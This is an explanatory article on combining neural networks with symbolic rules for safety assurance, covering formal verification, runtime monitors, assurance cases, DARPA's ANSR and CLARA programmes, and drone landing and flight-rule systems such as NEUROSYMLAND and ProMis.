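# Symbolic domain knowledge in learned systems, formal verification and assurance cases

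## Domain rules, specifications and assurance cases

Symbolic domain knowledge is knowledge of a field that people have written in a form with exact meaning, such as logic formulas, equations or programs, so that a machine can draw conclusions from it. Traffic law, flight rules, the physical limits of a power line and a company's refund policy can all take this form. A neural network instead stores what it has learned in many numerical weights, which training adjusts until the network's answers fit a set of examples. Usually no single weight stands for a red light or a speed limit.

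A neurosymbolic system combines a neural network with symbolic knowledge. In *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, Mättas, Järv and Tammet call a system neurosymbolic only if its symbols have defined semantics and the operations on those symbols constrain, check or otherwise take part in the network's training or its answers. A language model that only looks up a document before it replies does not meet this definition.

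In ordinary software, safety engineers can check a piece of code against the requirement it implements, but a neural network has no such piece of code. In June 2022 the Information Innovation Office of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) called for proposals on hybrid neural and symbolic systems that might close this gap. The call, *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)* (2022), says that the symbolic representation in such a hybrid can hold rules and constraints of the field and "enables verification against specification and construction of assurance arguments". It presents this as a vision for the programme to test, with a few encouraging early results. It also acknowledges that the rules in purely rule-based systems tend not to cover situations that nobody anticipated.

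Expressing domain knowledge in symbols, verifying a network against a specification, and building an assurance argument are separate tasks, and one can succeed without the others. An engineer may write a rule correctly but have no way to prove that the network follows it. A proof may also succeed for a rule that omits much of what matters on the road. Even a complete set of traffic-light rules would not supply the facts about cameras, brakes and weather that a safety argument requires.

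### The stop rule as a formula

Take the rule "if there is a pedestrian or a red light, stop". To write it in logic, one first chooses predicates, which are symbols that are true or false of a situation. Here three will do: *pedestrian*, *red* and *stop*. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) has the rule in this form, where ∨ means "or" and ⇒ means "if … then":

(pedestrian ∨ red) ⇒ stop

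A later overview of the same research, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, uses a two-way arrow, "if and only if":

(pedestrian ∨ red) ⇔ stop

The difference between the one-way and two-way formulas matters. The three predicates allow eight combinations of true and false. The one-way formula forbids three of them, those in which the car drives on despite a pedestrian, a red light or both. A car that never leaves its parking space satisfies this formula. The two-way formula also forbids a fourth case, stopping when there is neither, and so rules out the parked car. But it then requires the car to drive whenever there is no pedestrian or red light, even if a cyclist has fallen in front of it.

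Either formula can serve as a specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. Both belong to propositional logic, the simplest of the languages that engineers use for such rules. Others can express time, objects or motion:

| Language | What it can express | The stop rule, or a part of it |
|---|---|---|
| Propositional logic | True-or-false statements joined by "and", "or", "not", "if" | (pedestrian ∨ red) ⇒ stop |
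| Temporal logic | What must hold always, next, or within a time limit | always ((pedestrian ∨ red) ⇒ within 3 s: standing) |
| Logic program | Objects and relations, from which a program derives conclusions | must_stop(Car) :- ahead_of(P, Car), pedestrian(P). |
| Differential equations with inequalities | Continuous motion and its limits | x′ = v, v′ = −5, with x ≤ 10 until v = 0 |

In the logic program, ":-" means "if". In the last row, x is the distance in metres covered since braking began, v is the speed, and 5 m/s² is the deceleration from braking. A car at 10 m/s needs 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres to stop, which just meets the inequality.

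Restating a rule in another language can change what it requires. In the first row, "stop" is a command that a computer can issue at once, but in the second, "standing" is a state that a car at speed needs time to reach. Proving that the computer issues the command therefore doesn't prove that the car is standing.

### Four places to attach the rule

The formula has no bearing on the network until somebody connects the two. There are four common places to do this, and the guarantee depends on which one is used.

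The earliest is training, when an optimiser adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a measure of how far the network's answers are from the correct ones. The engineer adds to the loss a penalty that grows when the network's outputs conflict with the rule. Marconato and colleagues use the example of a dashcam image for which a network gives a probability of 0.9 to a red light and 0.2 to a pedestrian. If the two are independent, the probability of neither is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the probability of at least one is 0.92. A well-known penalty, the semantic loss, is the negative logarithm of the total probability that the network gives to all combinations of predicates that agree with both the rule and the correct label. Under the two-way rule, the penalty is about 0.08 if the correct label is "stop" and about 2.5 if it is "go", so a "go" label has a strong effect on the weights. Under the one-way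 rule, every combination agrees with "stop", so the penalty for an image labelled "stop" is zero and the network learns nothing from the rule on that image.

Such a penalty is a soft constraint, which discourages violations during training but does not rule them out afterwards. The formula is not used after training. Marconato and colleagues note that the network can still produce invalid outputs unless its semantic loss reaches exactly zero in training, and that even then it may produce them on new images.

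A second option is to build the rule into the network's last step. The network estimates the predicates, and a layer after it uses the formula to compute the action from them. For the image above, the layer gives "stop" a probability of 0.92 and "go" 0.08, and the car stops. An action that contradicts the predicates gets a probability of exactly zero. This makes the rule a hard constraint, meaning that the system is built so that its outputs cannot violate the rule, on new images as well as old ones. The layer can require a lot of computation, because in the worst case it must sum over every combination of predicates, and the number of combinations doubles with each predicate added.

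However, the guarantee covers only the symbols. If a pedestrian steps out at dusk and the network assigns a probability of 0.02 to *pedestrian* and 0.03 to *red*, the layer gives "go" a probability of 0.98 × 0.97, or about 0.95. The car drives on, and its action still satisfies the formula. The failure is in grounding, the link between a symbol and what it stands for in the world. (Writers on language models also use "grounding" for looking up and citing documents, a looser sense that Mättas and colleagues keep separate.) Grounding can fail even when every action is right, for example if the network reports pedestrians as red lights. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut.

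Engineers can also prove a property of the finished network without changing its training. Formal verification here means a mathematical proof, usually by machine, that a model of the system meets its specification for every input in a stated range, whereas testing covers only the inputs that somebody tried. The stop rule is difficult to verify because the network's inputs are pixels. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Xie, Kersting and Neider, 2022) discusses the related rule that a car must slow down for a stop sign. Stating that rule in terms of pixels would require describing every position, shape, angle and colour in which a stop sign can appear, and engineers who had such a description would not need machine learning to find stop signs.

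They get around this by training a second network solely to detect the sign and using it in the specification, which requires the driving network to output "decelerate" whenever the second network outputs "yes" for an image. To prove this property, the verifier gives each neuron a variable and an equation relating its value to those of the neurons before it. It then adds the negation of the property, which is that the second network outputs "yes" and the driving network outputs anything but "decelerate". A solver searches for values that satisfy all these constraints at once. If none exist, the property holds for all inputs. Otherwise, the values found specify an image on which the driving network breaks the rule.

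Xie and colleagues ran small experiments, using German traffic-sign photographs shrunk to 16 × 16 pixels, handwritten digits, and networks with a few dozen hidden neurons. For every traffic-sign network they tried, the solver proved that whenever the detector reported a given sign, the main network named the same sign. They suspect that the low resolution made this possible. For handwritten digits, one attempt to prove the same property timed out and all the others produced counterexamples. Even the successful proofs show only that two networks agree. If the detector misses a sign, the "if" part of the property is false, so the property holds trivially, whatever the car does.

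Tools have improved much since then, and the standard format for writing such properties now allows several networks in one specification. Yet Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still call the verification of neural networks an open problem. They also describe a basic gap between many verifiers, which use exact real arithmetic, and the networks that run on chips, which round their numbers at every step. Earlier rounds of the competition allowed a small tolerance, so one tool's proof and another tool's contradictory counterexample could both count as correct. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample whose output meets the conditions only to within 0.0001 still earns its points but cannot overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues admit that, for cases very near the boundary, no rule makes the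 verdict independent of the software that runs the network.

The last place is outside the network, in a runtime monitor, a separate component that checks a learned system's outputs during operation and can block or replace them. *A Survey on Verification and Validation, Testing and Evaluations* (Renkhoff, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes a version called a shield, which a program derives from rules in temporal logic. A shield can come after the network and replace an unsafe action with a safe one, changing as little as possible, or come before the network and give it only safe actions to choose from. For the stop rule, a shield would change "go" to "stop" whenever *pedestrian* or *red* is true.

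A monitor works with a network of any size because it requires no proof about the network's internals. It does need a reliable source for its predicates that is independent of the network. If it takes *pedestrian* from the same camera network it is checking, it will miss the pedestrians that network misses. The replacement action also has to be safe, and an emergency stop on a motorway may not be. The Information Innovation Office points out that a system which keeps falling back on its recovery routine stays safe but fails to do its job.

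### A proof and its assumptions

The problem with pixels does not arise when the network's inputs are physical quantities. In *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) consider a car driving along a straight road in a crosswind. A network takes the current and previous measurements of the car's sideways position and sets the correction to its sideways velocity. The goal is for the car never to leave the road, however long it drives.

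They split the proof in two. A solver proves a property of the network alone, for all inputs between −3.25 and 3.25:

|correction + 2 × (current reading) − (previous reading)| < 1.25

A theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a mathematical argument, then confirms that any controller with this property keeps the car on the road. The first half needs no physics, and the second treats the network as a black box.

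Substituting the network's property into the paper's equations of motion cancels the old positions and velocities. The car's next distance from the centre line is then at most the sum of four terms: the latest shift in the wind, the network's own slack, twice the current sensor error and once the previous one. Daggitt and colleagues assume that the wind shifts by at most 1 per time step and that the sensor is never off by more than 0.25. The sum is 1 + 1.25 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 3, so the car stays within 3 units of the centre and its sensor never reads beyond 3.25, which is exactly the range that the solver covered. The argument therefore repeats for every later step. If the sensor could be off by 0.5, the sum would rise to 3.75 and the readings could leave that range, and nobody has proved anything about the network outside it. The theorem would still be true, but it would not apply to this car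 because the assumption about sensor error would no longer hold.

Rules for such systems refer to physical quantities, such as metres and wind, while the solver works with the rescaled numbers that a network takes as input. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) and *Vehicle* (2024) call this mismatch the "embedding gap". *Vehicle* presents a language in which an engineer writes the rule once, in the units of the problem, together with the function that rescales the inputs. The tool compiles this specification into a training penalty and a solver query, and exports the verified specification to a theorem prover. Using a single specification also helps keep the parts of a proof consistent. Daggitt and colleagues describe an earlier attempt at a two-part proof in which the halves were joined with pen and paper, so only the care of the people doing it ensured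 that the property proved in one half was the property assumed in the other.

### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification from validation. Verification establishes whether a system meets its specified requirements. Validation, as Renkhoff and colleagues put it, concerns whether the system "performs as expected and delivers the desired result with sufficient accuracy". For a network that incorporates a written rule, validation also concerns whether the rule is the right specification.

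A compliance layer verifies the stop rule in one step, but the rule is plainly inadequate for real streets. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) contains a fuller version in ordinary English, intended for automatic translation into logic. In this version, the car must stop if and only if a red light or a traffic sign requires it, or something blocks the way, such as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a cyclist or any other obstacle. This covers the fallen cyclist but makes no exception for an ambulance. Marconato and colleagues give an exception of that kind, which lets the car proceed in an emergency if no pedestrian is on the street. None of these versions settles whether a person waiting on the pavement counts as a pedestrian, or whether a red light for the neighbouring lane counts as red.

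The symbolic form does help engineers find conflicts between rules. If an engineer adds "in an emergency with no pedestrian, go" to the original formula, a solver will report that the two rules contradict each other at a red light, and the engineer has to decide which takes priority. A network trained on thousands of examples of both kinds would learn some behaviour, and the conflict would go unreported. But a solver can compare only the rules it has, so if nobody writes a rule for cyclists, it will find no contradiction, and only people who know the road will notice that the rule is missing.

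### The elements of an assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. According to the Information Innovation Office, the assurance cases developed in an earlier DARPA programme were meant to support the claim that engineers have identified the major hazards and adequately dealt with their root causes. Industry standards govern the form in detail, but an assurance case has few elements. A claim is a statement that is supposed to be true. An argument is the reasoning for why certain smaller claims, taken together, would establish it. Evidence supports the smaller claims, and assumptions are what the argument takes for granted.

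For a car with the stop rule in a compliance layer, a much simplified case might look like this:

- Claim: on dry town streets by day, at up to 10 m/s, the car stops in time for pedestrians and red lights.
- Argument: the claim holds if each link from the street to the brakes holds, and if the rule is the right one.
  - Claim 1: when a pedestrian or a red light is ahead, the network sets the matching predicate to true.
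    - Evidence: error rates on labelled images from such streets.
    - Assumption: the streets in use resemble those in the images.
  - Claim 2: when either predicate is true, the output is "stop".
    - Evidence: the construction of the layer, or a proof.
    - Assumption: the software in the car computes what the proof's model computes.
  - Claim 3: after a "stop" command the car comes to a halt within 10 metres.
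    - Evidence: the braking equation and trials on a test track.
    - Assumption: the brakes and the road surface allow 5 m/s², and the command takes effect at once.
  - Claim 4: the rule covers what the car must stop for.
    - Evidence: a comparison with traffic law and with accident reports.
    - Assumption: other safeguards deal with cyclists, animals and fallen loads.

The words "on dry town streets by day, at up to 10 m/s" specify the operating domain, the range of conditions in which a system is designed and claimed to work. Without them, the assumption under claim 3 would be false whenever the streets were icy.

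The logic formula supports claim 2 with a statement that has no exceptions, which tests of a network can seldom provide. Claim 1 remains statistical, and the whole case is no stronger than that claim. If the network misses one pedestrian in a thousand, even a flawless layer behind it does not correct the miss. The formula also helps the other branches, though more modestly. Because it names *pedestrian* and *red*, engineers can see which error rates to measure for claim 1, and reviewers of claim 4 have a written statement they can dispute.

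### The RAIL scale and five questions

*The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026), by academic and industrial researchers who met at a Dagstuhl seminar, describes systems along four dimensions: reasoning, assurances, interfacing and learning. Its scale for assurances starts with networks trained without any requirements, which therefore need external checking. Networks whose designers treat requirements as soft or hard constraints are in the middle. The scale also covers verification after training, and it ends with networks "verified by design", which have the requirement built into the architecture.

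The training penalty clearly belongs among the soft constraints on this scale. The compliance layer is harder to place. Chiatti and colleagues put layers that give forbidden outputs zero probability in the middle. But when discussing physics, they describe assurance "by design" through architecture and cite a network called CCN+, which Marconato and colleagues describe as a layer that makes all outputs comply. Runtime monitoring is also in the middle, although a monitor can guard a network that would rank at the very bottom on its own.

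A larger difficulty is that the scale measures how tightly a requirement binds a network, and the stop rule has shown how much can go wrong with the binding intact. Chiatti and colleagues acknowledge this for physical laws, where an assurance is only as good as the structure that the designers assumed, and they call their treatment of all four dimensions qualitative, with definitions and metrics still to come. A single position on a scale would in any case hide the assumptions, which is where the crosswind car and the pedestrian at dusk came to grief. Five questions bring them out for any particular system:

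1. How do the engineers write the rule? The language fixes what the rule can mention, and the choice of predicates fixes what it leaves out.
2. Where do they attach it: in training, in a layer of the network, in a proof about the finished network, or in a monitor beside it?
3. What exactly do they prove, about which model of the system, and for which range of inputs? With a training penalty the answer may be "nothing".
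4. What do they assume about sensors, predicates, physics, software and the operating domain, and has anyone checked?
5. What does the safety argument gain? An exact result may settle one branch of an assurance case, replace evidence that testing could have supplied more cheaply, or support a claim on which the safety of the system hardly depends.

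## Drones that reason with written rules

The test mission for DARPA's ANSR programme is a drone flight over a crowded city. A soldier marks an area on a map, and the drone then works without help. It must navigate between buildings, identify who and what is in the streets, choose where to look next, and build a "common operating picture", a shared map of friendly, hostile and neutral people and vehicles. It would also carry an "effects" payload, a military term that includes weapons, with a human supervising its use. The Information Innovation Office cites this payload as a reason for requiring strong guarantees that the drone avoids collisions and completes its mission.

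### DARPA's diagnosis

When DARPA (2022) announced the programme, it gave two reasons why highly autonomous machines were still hard to achieve. Systems that learn from data are opaque and fragile and need unsustainable amounts of data and computing power. Systems built from written rules can be assured, but they handle real-world uncertainty badly.

In the full call for proposals, the Information Innovation Office attributes the shortcomings of neural networks to two causes. It says that a network cannot take in background knowledge, such as the context of a scene, and that its training treats each data set as unrelated to the others, although data sets often share underlying causes. Engineers who find a fault in a network can only retrain it, which may not fix the fault. The office also criticizes rule-based systems, citing Cyc, a knowledge base with tens of millions of rules that still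 falls short in many real tasks.

An earlier DARPA programme, Assured Autonomy, dealt with fragile networks by adding runtime monitors and recovery routines. The office complains that this approach leads to frequent fallback. A drone that climbs and hovers whenever its camera network is unsure will avoid collisions, but it may well return without a map. ANSR therefore aims to improve the learned part itself, so that the drone needs its backup less often.

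The office sketches a remedy that alternates between two kinds of learning. One step adjusts the network's weights to fit the data. The next searches for a combination of building blocks from the field, such as equations or small programs, that reproduces the same data, and feeds the result back into the training. The steps repeat until the symbolic part stops changing. The office calls this approach "notional" and leaves the teams free to choose others. It based its confidence partly on two prototypes. One learned to control a vehicle through small programs that people could read and verify, and it did not crash in an unfamiliar environment. The other used symbolic reasoning to correct a network's estimates of where objects were, and in several cases its accuracy was 30–40% above the baseline.

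ANSR's definition of a trustworthy system has three parts:

- The system is robust, both to changes that occur naturally in its field and to deliberate attacks.
- An assurance framework supports it, by producing and analysing different kinds of evidence about safety and risk.
- Its behaviour is predictable with respect to a specification and to models of "fitness".

None of these conditions requires a proof. A team could meet the first with tests and the second with a mixture of tests and theorems. A drone could also be perfectly predictable with respect to a specification that leaves out power lines.

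### Assured regions and the red team

The office asked the teams to divide such a drone's possible behaviour into "assured regions", where they can show that it meets its specification, and "regions of no-assurance", where they cannot. It did not expect anyone to prove that the drone always behaves well. Suppose the specification says that the drone must stay at least 5 metres from every building, and the engineers can prove that it does so in winds of up to 8 m/s. Stronger winds then belong to the region of no assurance. If the engineers relax the distance to 3 metres, they might be able to extend the proof to 10 m/s. The office wanted the assured region to cover as much as possible of what the mission requires, and it asked for methods to study this trade-off between a stricter rule and a wider guarantee. It also wanted the risk in the regions of no assurance to be quantified.

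Daggitt and colleagues' crosswind car had an assured region in this sense, bounded by the assumed limits on sensor error and wind. Such a region is useful in flight only if somebody can tell whether the drone is inside it. Wind is easy to measure, but a boundary such as "all pedestrians are visible to the camera" is hard to check because the drone would have to detect people its camera cannot see.

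The programme also has a red team that attacks the other teams' assurance claims. It changes the scenarios, for instance by altering which kinds of people and vehicles appear or how they move, tries to fool the learned components, and measures how much performance drops. The target is a drop of less than 5%.

That target covers only robustness. A drone that correctly identifies 60 of 100 vehicles in the training scenarios and 58 in the altered ones has lost about 3% of its performance and passes, even though it misses about two vehicles in five. The Information Innovation Office therefore sets a second goal, a tenfold improvement over existing baselines. In 2022 it projected 60% accuracy for recognising objects in video with a moderate amount of training data. An average can also hide the rare events that matter most for safety. If the altered scenarios cause one extra crash in fifty flights,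 the loss in completed flights is only 2%.

### Teams, tests and present status

DARPA's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023) lists eight organisations that would develop the algorithms, including the University of California, Los Angeles and Carnegie Mellon University. Four of the eight would also work on assurance: the research institute SRI International, Vanderbilt University, the University of California, Berkeley, and the aerospace company Collins Aerospace. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory would do the testing. According to *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning*, published by SRI, SRI's share of the funding is $5.4 million for TrinityNS, a framework that combines large pretrained models with logic programming.

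*Simulation-based Scenario Generation for Robust Hybrid AI for Autonomy* (Keno, Pioch and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated suburb, built by the company Systems & Technology Research with Microsoft, in which a drone searches for particular vehicles in snow, fog, wind and changing light. Alongside camera images, the drone receives symbolic facts, for example that the target car has a white garage to its right, that the car is probably in the south-west quarter, and that two streets are closed to the drone between certain times. Keno and colleagues call these keep-out zones "hard" constraints, meaning that a flight path crossing one breaks the rule, not that the drone's software prevents it.

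More than 9,000 scenario variations were generated for the programme's first evaluation. Teams could train flying and seeing separately. In the flying exercises, the simulator reports the target's true position whenever the target comes into a camera's view. In the seeing exercises, a planner supplies safe flight paths that are certain to pass the target. Separating them helps to locate faults, but a good score for flying assumes perfect grounding, the link that failed for the pedestrian at dusk.

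The paper describes how the evaluation is set up but contains no scores. At least one ANSR-funded team has used the benchmark to test its own system. That system, described in *NEUSIS* (2024), combines neural recognition, a probabilistic symbolic model of the surroundings and a route planner for search missions in the same simulator. A web search in October 2026 found no results for the programme as a whole, though some may exist. DARPA's official programme page, *ANSR*, gives the hypothesis but no findings. The original schedule had three phases over 48 months from January 2023, ending with live flights at military sites. Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* (2025) lists budgets that rise from $9.6 million in fiscal year 2023 to $19 million in 2025, then fall to $4 million in 2026. Its analyst attributes the fall to a reorganisation of budget lines and, "likely", to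 the programme nearing completion.

In February 2026 another part of the agency, the Defense Sciences Office, presented CLARA, a newer programme for combining learning with logical reasoning that has stricter targets. Grosof (2026), in *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)*, requires systems to be "fully verifiable" in both phases of the programme, with an error rate no higher than the state of the art. He defines verifiability as using automated proofs to check that a system's outputs are correct. The proofs must also be readable, with at most ten steps beneath any point a reader expands, and the time to reach an answer may grow only polynomially with the amount of knowledge in the system.

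ANSR's assured regions cover whole ranges of behaviour in advance, whereas CLARA requires a proof of each answer as the system produces it. The proof shows that the answer follows from the system's rules and facts. One of Grosof's examples is a rule against firing at a target too close to a school bus. If the camera network misses a bus, the system can still correctly prove that this rule does not forbid the shot. Only the limit on the error rate would count this as a failure, and the limit is relative to the error rate of today's systems, however high it may be.

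### From a camera image to a landing site

These questions are easier to follow in a smaller task, choosing where a drone should land. *NEUROSYMLAND* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for this, built mainly at Macquarie University in Sydney. The university is not among the ANSR teams. The drone has one ordinary camera and no ground markers to guide it.

A small neural network first labels every pixel of the image as paved area, grass, water, person, tree, wall or one of about a dozen other classes. This step, called segmentation, is the only neural one. Ordinary geometry software then groups neighbouring pixels with the same label into regions, discards tiny ones, and estimates whether each region is large, flat and regular in shape. It also computes relations between regions, such as whether one contains another or lies near it.

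The result is a probabilistic scene graph. Each region is a node with probabilities, such as 0.9 for "paved area", and each relation is a link with its own probability. When a region has several neighbours, the software can combine the probabilities of those relations. *Human-Inspired Neuro-Symbolic World Modeling and Logic Reasoning for Interpretable Safe UAV Landing* (Qian, Deng and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and longer paper on the system, gives the formula: if a region is near one obstacle with probability x and near another with probability y, it is near at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). If x is 0.5 and y is 0.4, that probability is 0.7.

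The rules come next. They are in Scallop, a programming language for logic with probabilities. Three of those in the 2025 paper read, with slight simplification:

- landable(x) :- paved(x) or dirt(x) or grass(x).
- hazard(x) :- landable(x), tree(y), near(x, y).
- safe(x) :- landable(x), not hazard(x).

Under the last rule, a region with the right surface counts as safe unless a hazard rule applies. It therefore still counts as safe if the network overlooks an object or if nobody wrote a rule for a danger that is present. If the rule instead required positive evidence that the ground is clear, the drone would probably refuse many good sites.

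OpenAI's language model o3 drafted the rules before any flight. Experts reviewed the landing sites the draft rules produced and the rules behind each choice, and wrote comments in plain English, for example that the drone should keep further from small obstacles. The model then revised the rules. Qian and colleagues report that this took at most two rounds. The rules are fixed during operation, and the drone does not use a language model.

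A region with a high enough safety score must then pass a check over several consecutive video frames. If any frame shows a hazard, or the region's outline jumps about, the region's score becomes zero. The system ranks the remaining sites with weights that depend on the mission, favouring sites near the centre of the image in an emergency and sites close to the person in need in a rescue. Changing the mission changes only this ranking, so an urgent mission cannot override a hazard rule. The hazard rule is a hard constraint on the symbols, in the terms used for the stop rule.

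### The k most likely proofs

In Scallop, a proof is a chain of facts and rules that leads to a conclusion, though it does not show that the facts are true. According to Qian and colleagues, Scallop weights each proof by the product of its facts' probabilities, keeps only the k proofs with the highest weights, and combines them into a score.

Take a region that is paved with probability 0.9 and has three suspicious objects around it. Each gives one proof that the region is a hazard:

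| Object | Probability that the label is right | Probability that it is near | Weight of the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504 |
| Obstacle | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.270 |
| Tree | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.090 |

With k = 2, the engine drops the tree. The usual way to combine the other two is to ask how likely it is that at least one of them holds. Both need the region to be paved, so that fact should count only once. If the facts are independent, the person is a nearby hazard with probability 0.56 and the obstacle with probability 0.30, and the score for "hazard" is

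0.9 × (1 − 0.44 × 0.70) ≈ 0.62.

With the tree included it would be 0.65, and with k = 1 only 0.50.

Proofs are left out because an exact answer can take too much computation. The number of combinations can keep doubling, as it does in the compliance layer for the stop rule. Grosof gives the example of a general probability distribution over 600 statements, which has 2⁶⁰⁰ entries, more than a 1 followed by 180 zeros. If the statements fall into 60 independent groups of ten, about 61,000 entries are enough.

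Dropping proofs can lower the score for "hazard" but never raise it, so any error makes a region look safer than the facts warrant. The difference is slight when one or two hazards dominate, as in the table. But if a region that is certainly landable has ten separate weak hazards, each with a probability of 0.1, the full hazard score is 0.65, while the three best proofs give only 0.27. Pooling the neighbours in the scene graph reduces this error when the hazards are all of one kind.

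Engineers can also use Scallop in training, by passing corrections back through the proofs to the network. This risks reasoning shortcuts, and researchers at the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory have tested Scallop models for them. In NEUROSYMLAND the network learns its labels separately from the rules, so the rules can neither distort nor improve what it learns to label *person*.

### Seventy-two simulated landings

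Qian and colleagues tested the system on 72 scenes in the simulator AirSim, among them streets, car parks, industrial yards and construction sites. People had marked the safe zones in advance, and a method succeeded if the landing point it chose lay inside one. There were five methods for comparison:

- PEACE, which adjusts its own text prompts to a model that marks image areas matching a description.
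- SegOpticalFlow, which uses the same pixel labels as NEUROSYMLAND and judges sites by how the image moves between frames.
- SafeUAV, a small network that estimates depth and marks safe areas.
- LLMExplain, a small vision-language model that receives the image and the safety rules as text.
- DetFOL, a version of NEUROSYMLAND with hand-written rules that are simply true or false.

| Method | Scenes where it named a site | Site was safe | Safe, of all 72 scenes | Safe, of sites named |
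|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEUROSYMLAND | 72 | 61 | 85% | 85% |
| DetFOL | 71 | 58 | 81% | 82% |
| PEACE | 72 | 57 | 79% | 79% |
| SegOpticalFlow | 63 | 53 | 74% | 84% |
| SafeUAV | 72 | 47 | 65% | 65% |
| LLMExplain | 72 | 37 | 51% | 51% |

NEUROSYMLAND has the most successes, but its lead is small. If the 72 scenes were a random sample, a 95% confidence interval for its success rate would be about 75% to 91%, which includes the success rates of both DetFOL and PEACE. The scoring may also have lowered the success counts of PEACE and SafeUAV. Those two methods mark whole areas, and the experimenters took the centre of the largest area as the landing point. That point can fall outside the marked area, for example in the water when the area is a paved ring around a pool.

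The last column matters more for safety. The sites SegOpticalFlow chose were safe about as often as NEUROSYMLAND's, but it declined to choose in nine of the 72 scenes. NEUROSYMLAND always chose a site, and 11 of its choices were unsafe. Its rules therefore produced eight more safe landings than SegOpticalFlow, and one more unsafe landing. ANSR's complaint about constant fallback would count in favour of this tradeoff. Whether it is a good one depends on what happens after a refusal. A drone with enough battery can look elsewhere, or hand over to a backup, whose own failure rate must then be counted.

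Clearance from obstacles shows a similar pattern. Qian and colleagues measured it only for successful landings, and in pixels, which don't convert to a fixed distance in metres. NEUROSYMLAND's median clearance was 120 pixels, compared with 84 for PEACE. But in the tightest fifth of its landings, NEUROSYMLAND came within 28 pixels of an obstacle, compared with 42 for PEACE and 41 for DetFOL. The probabilistic rules found sites in more scenes than the strict rules did, and some of those sites were close to obstacles.

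LLMExplain chose among the same candidate sites and also had the safety rules, but as sentences in a prompt. It did far worse than the systems that executed their rules as programs. It used Microsoft's Phi-3.5 Vision, a small model from 2024, so the result is weak evidence of how today's large models would do with the same prompt.

Another 100 trials were hardware-in-the-loop tests, in which the software ran on the kind of small computer a drone could carry and processed images recorded from the simulator. They measured speed and resource use, not success rate. One assessment took about 1.04 seconds, of which building the scene graph took 53%, image processing 41%, and Scallop's reasoning 2%. SafeUAV was about eight times faster. Qian and colleagues consider one assessment per second sufficient, but their scenes contained few moving objects. A person running at 4 m/s covers 4 metres in that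 second, and a check over five frames takes about five seconds.

### When the labels are wrong

The main limitation that Qian and colleagues acknowledge is that segmentation errors produce false predicates, to which the system then applies its rules. In one scene the network labelled the pavement as gravel and some pipes as paved area. No rule could correct this, because the rules took the network's labels as input. The 2025 paper attributes all 11 failures to constraints of this kind, though it cautiously describes them as "not failures of reasoning alone".

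Probabilities help when the network is unsure, because a real person given a probability of 0.5 still adds to the hazard score. They don't help when the network is confidently wrong, as with the pedestrian at dusk.

For each verdict, the system can list the rules that applied and the facts that made them apply. In a skateboard park, the rule against landing near a person applied in nine frames, with an average proof weight of 0.89, and the rules about obstacles and walls applied in four frames each. An engineer who finds the required distance too short can change one number without retraining the network. After a bad landing, engineers can tell from the list whether a rule was missing or a label was false, which require different repairs. They can also use this record to organise the evidence about failures in an assurance case.

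The record is not a formal verification of the system, which Qian and colleagues leave to future work with a theorem prover. Nobody has yet proved even that the rules have no gaps, for example that every region within a given distance of a labelled person counts as a hazard. Such a proof would be feasible because the rules are short and their vocabulary is fixed. It would settle one branch of the safety argument but would not change the success rate of 61 out of 72.

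### Flight rules as a map of probabilities

Many flight rules depend on where the drone is, whereas landing rules depend on what its camera sees at that moment. Under European rules for low-risk drone flights, a drone must never fly over an assembly of people, and other rules set minimum distances. *Probabilistic Mission Design for Neuro-Symbolic Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Kohaut, Flade and colleagues, 2025) presents ProMis, a system from the Technical University of Darmstadt and the Honda Research Institute. For each point on a map, ProMis computes the probability that a drone there would satisfy such rules.

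The rules and the uncertain facts go into a single probabilistic logic program. Two of its facts might be:

- 0.25 :: over(x0, assembly_of_people)
- distance(x0, urban_area) ~ normal(100, 1)

The first gives a probability of 0.25 that people are assembled at the point x0. In the second, the distance from x0 to the nearest urban area is uncertain and follows a bell curve centred on 100 metres. Some of these numbers come from public maps, which contain errors, so ProMis makes 50 copies of the map, randomly shifts the features in each by a few metres, measures the distance in every copy, and calculates the average and spread of the results. Other numbers come from neural networks. One network in the experiments compares satellite photographs from different dates to estimate where new buildings have appeared, which also helps to find where the map is out of date.

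The program calculates the probability that the rules hold at a point by finding every combination of true and false facts that satisfies them, multiplying the probabilities within each combination, and adding up the results. One example program in the paper allows flights within sight of the operator, which means up to 100 metres away in clear weather and 50 metres in fog, with a 10% chance of fog. Suppose the map puts a point 95 metres from the operator, with a standard deviation of 5 metres. The point is within 100 metres with probability 0.84, and almost certainly not within 50. The chance that a drone there is in sight is therefore 0.9 × 0.84 ≈ 0.76. The program also allows flights over parks. If the point lies over a park with an independent probability of 0.3, the chance that at least one permission applies rises to 1 − 0.24 × 0.7 ≈ 0.83.

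Because the rules are separate from the map data, the same program works in other places. Kohaut and colleagues applied it without changes to a city park, a bay on the Baltic Sea, a large road junction and a railway line. They also had a language model, DeepSeek, write such a program from an operator's description in English. The compiler rejects programs with syntax errors, but a program can pass this check and still mean the wrong thing.

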